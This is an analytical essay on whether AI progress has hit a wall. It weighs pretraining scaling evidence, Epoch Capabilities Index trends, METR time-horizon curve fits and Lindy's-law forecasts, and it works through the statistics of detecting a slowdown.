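GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after the disappointing reports about Orion, became the best-known test. It scores 137.6 on the index, compared with 128.8 for GPT-4o. (Lorica's figure of 127 for GPT-4o comes from a different fit of the index.) That is a large gain for nine months. GPT-4.5's score was also the best of any model that did not reason before answering. It was about two points above Epoch's trend line for such models, although GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models that determine that line.

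But people compared GPT-4.5 with the other models available. o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8, three days before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version scores 134.3 on the general index, three points below GPT-4.5, so a model can score higher overall and still be less competitive in the market its developer cares about most.

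GPT-4.5 is therefore some evidence against a hard wall for pretraining, but not strong evidence. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, so outsiders can't calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Some of its gain over GPT-4o may also come from nine months of improvements in data and methods. The evidence that pretraining had become poor value is stronger. Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and cost users a small fraction as much.

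#### GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI broke its pattern of greatly increasing pretraining compute with each generation when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Another hundredfold increase would have taken about 10^27 operations, but Transformer reports that Epoch estimates GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 150.0, more than twelve points higher than GPT-4.5.

In an older version of the index, Epoch AI scored InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, at 104.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was therefore about 21 points, compared with about 24 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the range for InstructGPT's score is very wide and reaches down to 80. Epoch AI separately compared the benchmarks that people cared about in each period and also found dramatic gains in both steps. So OpenAI achieved a similar improvement with GPT-5 without the usual increase in pretraining.

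This is almost no evidence about what a hundredfold larger pretraining run would have achieved, because OpenAI did not try one. Transformer gives two reasons. The first is a shortage of chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Scaling up from the number of chips that reportedly trained GPT-4 gives 800,000, more than OpenAI had. OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. The second reason is that reinforcement learning was offering similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described pretraining as on hold until the cheap gains from reasoning run out, rather than dead.

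Most of the people who gave these explanations expected scaling to resume, and a company that had found pretraining useless would have acted in much the same way. The chip shortage, at least, can be checked with arithmetic.

xAI did spend heavily. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 146.9, slightly below OpenAI's o3 of that April. Some people credited xAI with a run of 10^27 operations, but Transformer calls this dubious and cites other estimates close to 10^26. Epoch's own figure of about 5 × 10^26 covers all of the model's training. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to force its way to a result with money because better algorithms are hard to find. Grok 4 is good evidence that compute alone does not put a company in the lead. It is weaker evidence about scale, because nobody knows what xAI would have achieved with the same methods and a tenth of the compute.

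#### Gemini 3, Mythos Preview and GPT-6

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the record in November 2025 with 153.1, seven points above June's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote on X that both pretraining and later training had improved, and that he saw no walls. His statement is useful because he had seen the internal results, but he was also promoting a product. Google did not publish the training compute or a loss curve. Pretraining can also improve through better text and model design, so even if he was right, the gain may not have come from scale.

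Claude Mythos Preview is even harder to use as evidence. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could find and fix security flaws before its wider release. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Epoch had published no official score for it, so early claims about its place on the trend relied on outsiders' estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 165 on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity, three points above GPT-5.5, but that score can't be put on the general chart. Its effects outside benchmarks were easier to see. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. All of this suggests a very capable model, but any figure for its size or pretraining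 compute is an outside guess, and an argument that Mythos vindicated pretraining depends on such guesses.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data center project. That would make it the test people had been waiting for, since Epoch's researchers had expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Its score of 169 is about seven points above OpenAI's previous best. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

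| Model | Compared with | Gain in points | Pretraining compute | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.5 | 5.8 times as much | Very little |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | 8.8 | More, amount unpublished | Nine months of new data and methods |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 12.4 | Less, by Epoch's estimate | Much more reinforcement learning, reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 7.2 | Unpublished | Pretraining methods and later training |
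| Mythos Preview | No general score | Unknown | Unpublished, outside guesses only | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 Pro | About 7 | Unpublished | Reinforcement learning, alignment |

For pretraining alone, then, the public record shows no hard wall, meaning no clear case where a developer used much more compute with otherwise similar methods and the model didn't improve. There was a pause, at least at OpenAI, which for a year or more after GPT-4.5 had better uses for its chips than a bigger pretraining run. It is unclear whether each tenfold increase in pretraining compute helps less now than it did in 2023. The Llama comparison is the only reasonably controlled one here, and it is more than two years old. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are the best reason to think that more pretraining could still bring gains, but they don't establish what those gains cost.

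### Did progress speed up?

The mixture of causes that spoils these models as tests of pretraining matters much less for overall progress. There the question is only whether scores rose, and how fast. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change of speed in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
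- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several sets of problems, among them its own very difficult FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
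|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Line with a possible break | Straight, with at most one bend | One change of rate |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
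| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t nears t₀ |

Epoch constrained the last five so that they could not bend downward. It did not constrain the two separate lines or the line with a break in this way, so either could have ended with a lower slope. The study could therefore have found a slowdown, but not a ceiling.

Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts, not by how closely they fitted old data. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed later ones. Then it added the next model, fitted everything again and repeated this until the data ran out. The main result was the typical miss over the following six months. (Technically this is the root mean square error. Misses of 1, 2 and 3 points give about 2.2, slightly more than their plain average,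 because squaring gives large misses extra weight.)

The choice of models could also bias the result. If companies start releasing small updates more often, progress can seem to speed up on a chart of record holders even when ability grows no faster. Epoch therefore ran the comparison on four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, either held flat between records or connected by straight lines. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch also dropped single models, or blocks of days, and checked whether a different curve came out best. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

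#### Three measures against one

Progress had sped up on the general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch's later data for its index, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 in mid-September 2024 and the line for the rest at 132.6. By the end of February 2025, the gap had grown from about five points to eight.

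WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for in their recent reinforcement learning. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

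WeirdML's straight line on this scale means that models kept improving at their old rate, which is evidence against a speedup everywhere but does not support a wall. WeirdML may even be more typical than the three measures that accelerated, which consist largely of programming and mathematics, the areas that have gained most from reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

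#### Were reasoning models the cause?

The timing is less clear-cut than the two lines suggest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed the break in its index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and found that progress was nearly twice as fast afterwards. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this as a problem and adds that several models without reasoning lie on the faster trend.

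Part of the mismatch may come from the method. The fitted line can bend but not jump, so if scores jump in September, the best fit starts climbing some months earlier. But the scores also support the objection. The best score among models without reasoning rose by 11 points from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later. Epoch's average for such models is only 6 points a year because it also covers the flat year before. Models without reasoning were thus improving quickly in the same year that the reports of a wall came out. Some of that improvement may be due to better training after pretraining, which was also used on ordinary models. Epoch concedes that "reasoning" stands for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more inference compute.

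In a note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI, that Anthropic's came only in late 2025, and that each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. If so, what METR found at Anthropic could be due to the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning there rather than to AI's help with research.

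Epoch's scores only partly fit this. Anthropic's best model gained 15 points in the year to February 2025, only 5 in the next seven months, and then almost 16 in the eight months to June 2026. Anthropic's progress clearly sped up in late 2025, but it had slowed earlier that year, so "one doubling" is too simple a description. Each company also has so few models that dividing the record this way makes every slope much less certain.

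### The record up to November 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, based on 13 and 10 record-setting models respectively. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower trend ends in February 2025 and doesn't show how fast models without reasoning would be improving now.

The table compares some of the record holders with the 14-point trend. Epoch fitted the line to the models up to Claude Fable 5, which is partly why those models are close to it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later, so the line is a forecast for them.

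| Release | Record holder | Score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 166 | About +3 |
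| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | About +6 |

Another small plateau occurred between June and September 2026, when the race between labs seemed to have paused. When Epoch downloaded its data on September 1, Fable 5 had been the top model for twelve weeks, and the trend had risen almost three points above it. Within weeks, GPT-6 Astra had more than closed the gap.

Scores also change after a release. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 in mid-September, almost exactly on the trend. Five weeks later Mantell and Stewart gave it 169. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 over the same weeks, so part of Astra's gain probably came from refitting the scale. A three-point revision equals two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Conclusions based on a new model's distance from the trend line in its first week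 are likely to contain errors of that size.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set the current record, 174, on November 9. That score is about five months ahead of the trend. In September, Epoch forecast with 90% probability that any new record set that week would fall between about 164 and 174, so the score is at the very top of that range. Bogaart and her colleagues call it just one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, so the record is less likely to be a fluke in a single model's score, though both scores come from the same set of benchmarks.

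The index had changed a few days earlier. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the new version, which gives better-founded ranges for each score. Bogaart and colleagues found that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, too little to explain a six-point gap. One possible weakness is how the index handles perfect scores. Its formula never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability, and the calculation has to replace it with a slightly lower value. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice of replacement value affects the results. It matters most for the newest models, which have the most scores near the top.

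The newest results from outside Epoch support the same conclusion. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues published *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* on November 26, 2026, with results from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering, and the researchers judged Google's new Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement. The test was only a few weeks old, so it provides little evidence about the rate of progress, but it covers work outside the usual mathematics and programming.

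High scores still don't mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This finding is about the level of ability, and it would support a plateau only if the newest models did no better than their predecessors on the same tasks.

The record since September 2024 is therefore hard to reconcile with a plateau of any length in overall AI progress. There was good reason to expect one in early 2025, when labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep up the growth of reinforcement learning compute for only one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Most of that time has passed, and the latest scores are above the trend. Progress may have slowed in skills that these benchmarks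 hardly measure. But in programming and mathematics, where the evidence is best, progress has been faster since late 2024 than before anyone reported a wall.

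## Can a fitted curve show where progress will stop?

METR's best-known chart plots the time horizons of successive frontier models on a logarithmic axis, with a straight line through them. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Such growth must eventually meet some limit, but people disagree about whether the points on the chart already show where that limit is.

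METR's line is an exponential curve:

h = e^(β₀ + β₁d)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon and d is its release date. METR finds the constants β₀ and β₁ by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of h. The line explains 98% of the variation in that logarithm.

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a different curve to the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated February 9, 2026. They took METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and used a sigmoid:

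h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ₁ and δ₂ together determine the date of the inflection point. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues included the newer models and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they wrote.

### Fifteen models and two curves

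The sigmoid seemed to fit far better. Its mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, the curves typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

Ge and colleagues call their own comparison unfair, with good reason. They fitted the sigmoid by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted the exponential by minimizing squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. They judged both curves by squared errors in the horizon, which only the sigmoid had been fitted to minimize. They also tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it, and the sigmoid has three adjustable constants to the exponential's two.

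The choice of measure matters a great deal. A sigmoid is symmetrical about its inflection point, so its ceiling is twice its height there. On the tasks METR used at the time, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. An inflection point in early June would therefore be at about 103 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes. If a sigmoid with that ceiling and inflection date also passes through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes, it gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes.

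On METR's logarithmic scale, that is off by a factor of about 90. In squared minutes, the error is only 29, no larger than the error from missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon by 3%. The sigmoid's low error therefore mostly reflects how well it fits a handful of models from 2025.

Progress across those models had slowed temporarily. The horizon doubled about every 100 days from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025. Over the next seven months, from o3 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it rose only from 94 to 173 minutes, a doubling time of about eight months. The fitted sigmoid predicted a ceiling because of that slowdown.

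### What the next models did

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the ceiling when the preprint came out. METR added it to its chart in December 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, though this was weak evidence by itself because the 95% range ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours | 95% range in hours | METR's task suite |
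|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 | 5.3–66 | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 16 or more | Too high to measure reliably | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40, a work week | Not given | November 2026 |

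Part of the rise comes from a change in the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised o3's horizon from 94 to 121 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that, although the bottom of its range is almost at the ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon is about three times the ceiling.

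METR's estimates also depend on its methods. In March, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). But even another cut of that size would leave Opus 4.6 far above the ceiling.

Results on individual tasks give more direct evidence. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Even if a fitted horizon is badly off, a model whose ability had leveled off at three and a half hours would be unlikely to do so well on tasks more than twice as long.

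*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in this update, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The human times in the newest suite are mostly estimates, so 40 hours is a rough figure, but it is still more than ten times the ceiling of the original sigmoid.

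METR's long-run exponential also failed, but it underestimated progress, whereas critics had feared it would overestimate it. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes would have given a little over eight hours in September 2026. Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this was far too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The November results make her January forecast look too low, but they don't yet reach the revised one.

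The shortening doubling time is a problem for a single sigmoid, because percentage growth along such a curve can only slow. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the 1.1 suite, it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is poor evidence of a slowdown from 89 days, because it comes from different tasks and a different period.

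### Can a chain of sigmoids look exponential?

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the simple sigmoid. They also proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pretraining and any later training that doesn't teach reasoning. Reasoning ability is zero for models that weren't trained to reason. Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection point is November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning kept the overall horizon growing fast.

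A series of such improvements can look like one steady exponential. Suppose a new technique multiplies the horizon by eight over 21 months and then stops helping, just as another technique begins to do the same. The horizon still doubles every seven months on average, and a logarithmic chart shows a slightly wavy line. Nobody could tell from the chart alone whether a third technique was coming.

They also proved a theorem about the product of k sigmoids with the same steepness and evenly spaced inflection points. Early on, the product's percentage growth rate is about k times that of a single sigmoid, and it drops by about one sigmoid's early rate each time another sigmoid passes its inflection point. With three sigmoids, growth falls from about three times that rate to two, then one, and finally zero. A growth rate that only declines can't explain why METR's trend sped up. The fitted model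 can account for the speed-up because the "1 +" in its formula allows reasoning to contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal later.

The two-part model had a mean squared error of 203.7, lower than METR's exponential but much higher than the simple sigmoid. This comparison is unfair too, because they fitted the two-part model to the results on individual tasks rather than to the finished horizons. When they replaced its two sigmoids with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.7, and they took that as support for flattening. But the simple sigmoid had the lowest error of all, and later models contradicted it within weeks, so fitting old models closely evidently didn't mean a curve would predict the next one.

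The two-part model has not done well either. By their account, its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then levels off. Continuing the 196-day doubling from GPT-5.1 Codex Max puts both curves at about 6.4 hours on that date, but Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours or more. Both abilities would be past their inflection points by then, so neither could more than double again. That limits the model's horizon to about 26 hours, well below the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The changes in task suite could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

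The broader idea can accommodate this with a third sigmoid for whatever improved models in 2026. But enough sigmoids added together can fit almost any rising record after the fact, which makes the idea weak as a forecasting method. To forecast a plateau with it, someone would need to show that the latest source of progress is running out and that nothing is ready to replace it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and they leave estimating the chance of one to people who know the field.

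### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

METR overstates the case when it calls a sigmoid a poor fit because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. A sigmoid with a distant ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, so it would fit about as well. METR's better objection is that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

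Whether a fitted curve shows a ceiling can depend on a single model. A sigmoid that passes exactly through METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes), GPT-5 (138 minutes) and GPT-5.1 Codex Max (173 minutes) levels off at about 197 minutes. If the last model is replaced with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days later and had a horizon of 289 minutes, no sigmoid of this kind passes through the three points, because growth then speeds up.

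Smaller errors also matter. Suppose three invented models come out at equal intervals, with horizons of 10, 20 and x minutes. The sigmoid through all three has a ceiling of 400 / (40 − x) minutes.

| Third model's horizon in minutes | Ceiling in minutes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 40 |
| 35 | 80 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 39 | 400 |
| 40 | None, growth is exponential |
| 41 | None, growth is faster than exponential |

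An increase from 38 to 39 minutes, less than 3%, doubles the ceiling. Estimates of real horizons are uncertain by far more than that. More models help, but if they all lie well below the inflection point, they mostly constrain how fast the curve rises, not its ceiling.

This follows from the sigmoid's growth rate, which is proportional to 1 − h/γ, where h is the model's horizon and γ is the ceiling. When the horizon is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

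Epidemics have the same property. In a simple model where everyone eventually catches the disease, a hundred cases slow its growth by 1% in a town of 10,000 people and by 0.001% in a city of 10 million. Daily case counts would look the same in both places. A forecaster could tell the eventual totals apart only by knowing each place's population, which the curve doesn't show.

Even a model of how a disease spreads may not be enough to predict when an epidemic will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections during the growth phase when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strong enough to cause one. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths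 diverged very quickly. The problem remained when they used error-free artificial data.

AI forecasters have no equivalent of a town's population. The closest are the stock of human text and the supply of chips, but developers can partly get around both limits, and neither can be converted directly into a time horizon.

A fitted ceiling also depends on the horizon scale, which is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, accounts for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every horizon by the same factor, its trend line would keep the same slope, but a fitted ceiling would be too high by that factor.

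A bend in the chart may also come from the scale rather than the models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The record rose from about 5 minutes to nearly an hour between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth in those two years may have required little improvement in the models.

The curve could bend upwards for a similar reason. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging into independent pieces but routinely split a year-long software project among a team. If AI systems could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, groups of them might handle much longer projects by dividing up the work. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without much improvement in the underlying model. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a large project well is itself a long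 task.

The models released since February rule out a ceiling near three and a half hours, but not a higher one. If the ceiling were 400 hours, or ten work weeks, growth would have slowed by only 10% by the time the horizon reached 40 hours. That would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 146, which is within METR's 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. Ge and colleagues were right that the data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

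### Do trends last about as long again?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. His complaint is about people who assume that it will flatten just when they happen to be looking. He gives three examples:

- The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they then kept falling.
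- Forecasts of solar power in the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed yearly installations leveling off, and they kept growing.
- The sigmoid from Ge and colleagues flattened just before the next model landed far above it.

These examples show that forecasters can make the same mistake for years, but not how common this is, because Alexander chose forecasts that had failed. The International Energy Agency, which publishes the *Outlook*, describes its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, not predictions. Ge and colleagues said they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to produce a rigorous one themselves.

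Alexander includes a trend that did stop, the aircraft speed record. It rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to jets, and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. An American SR-71 spy plane set that record in July 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it. He attributes the end partly to the limits of ramjets, engines that use a plane's speed to compress the air, and partly to a lack of interest in paying for anything faster.

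Weak demand is the better explanation for the plateau in jet speeds. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,000 kilometers an hour in 1967, so the jet record of 3,500 was not a physical limit on flight. Governments and airlines had little use for faster jets at the price, and no curve fitted to earlier speeds could have shown what buyers would want.

#### Where the 22% comes from

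Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. When nobody understands that, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will go on for about as long as it already has. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, and he gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within another two years.

The calculation assumes that we are seeing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted seven years will end within two more only if its total life is less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it must have passed. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

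More generally, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting at least t more years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a median of seven years left. But the rule is extremely vague, since the central 90% range for that trend runs from about four more months to 133 more years.

Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is only the median. The mean is infinite, because very long durations don't become unlikely fast enough. A different version of the rule does have a mean of seven more years. Its chance of lasting another t years is the square of the chance in the first version, so the median is about 2.9 years and the chance of an end within two years is 40%. Both versions are Pareto distributions, which Alexander mentions, but he says he isn't sure what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI.

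#### Objections to the rule

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander writes that for a mysterious trend, the median time until its shape changes should equal the time since its last change. METR's trend has changed since 2019, speeding up around the time reasoning models arrived. The table applies his formula to three possible starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026, also the median time left | Chance that it ends within two years |
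|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition | 13.6 years | 13% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% |

In the last row, which follows his wording most closely, a change within two years is slightly more likely than not. But the change could be another acceleration, since the rule doesn't distinguish between a trend that flattens and one that steepens.

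A second objection is that people rarely know as little as the rule assumes. The physicist J. Richard Gott had proposed the same reasoning in 1993, and another physicist, Carlton Caves, challenged him to bet on the lives of particular dogs. By the rule, a dog over ten has an even chance of living to twice its age, but anyone who knows about dogs would bet against that. People also know a lot about AI, including how fast companies are adding chips and how much of their training compute already goes to reinforcement learning.

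We are also probably not looking at a random moment, because analysts write about a trend when it is dramatic, and perhaps especially when it seems about to break. In July 1976, 70 years after the first official airspeed record, the rule would have given about a 3% chance that the trend in airspeed would end within two years, but it had just ended. An aircraft engineer who knew the budgets could have made a much better forecast, though one miss doesn't refute a rule about probabilities.

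Alexander asks anyone who expects AI progress to stop short of some level either to present a model of what drives it or to explain why they reject Lindy's law. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 1.1 suite, takes the first option. It put growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace, but not stop, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. METR's November figures don't show that slowdown, because a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year. But the post's prediction is easier to test than a ceiling read off a curve, because it gives a cause and a date.

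## How many releases does it take to detect a change?

Four models in a row set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between April and October 2025: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. A straight line through their scores rises by 7.7 points a year, little more than half the usual 14. In October, an observer could have concluded that the rate of progress had nearly halved, but within ten weeks GPT-5.2 Pro brought the record back to the old trend line.

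Epoch AI lists 13 record holders from September 2024 to June 2026, which make ten overlapping runs of four. The slopes of these runs range from about 8 to 19 points a year, even though the whole series is close to a straight line.

### The error in a slope

How far a fitted slope is likely to be wrong depends on the number of releases n, the time d between them in years, and the scatter s, which is the typical distance of a score from the trend line. For evenly spaced releases,

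standard error of the slope = s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

The standard error is the typical gap between the fitted slope and the true one. Epoch's 13 record holders scatter by about 1.2 points around their line, so 1.5 is a slightly cautious value for s. With one release a quarter, d is 0.25 years and s/d is 6. For four releases, n(n² − 1)/12 is 5, so the standard error is 6/√5, or about 2.7 points a year.

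A common rule is to take a change seriously once it exceeds two standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in 20. The last three columns of the table give the size, in standard errors, of three possible slowdowns from a rate of 14 points a year.

| Quarterly releases | Time covered | Standard error (points a year) | Full stop | Halving to 7 | Fall to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
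| 3 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 9 months | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12 months | 1.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 15 months | 1.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

A full stop stands out after three releases, a halving after four, and a fall to 11 only after six.

Even then, an observer can miss the change, because the fitted slope may come out too high. The test would detect a full stop after three releases about nine times in ten, and a halving after four releases about three times in four. It would detect a fall to 11 only about one time in five after four releases, and slightly more than half the time after six. So if the last four models were "on trend", that shows that progress hasn't stopped, but it is only weak evidence that progress hasn't slowed by a fifth.

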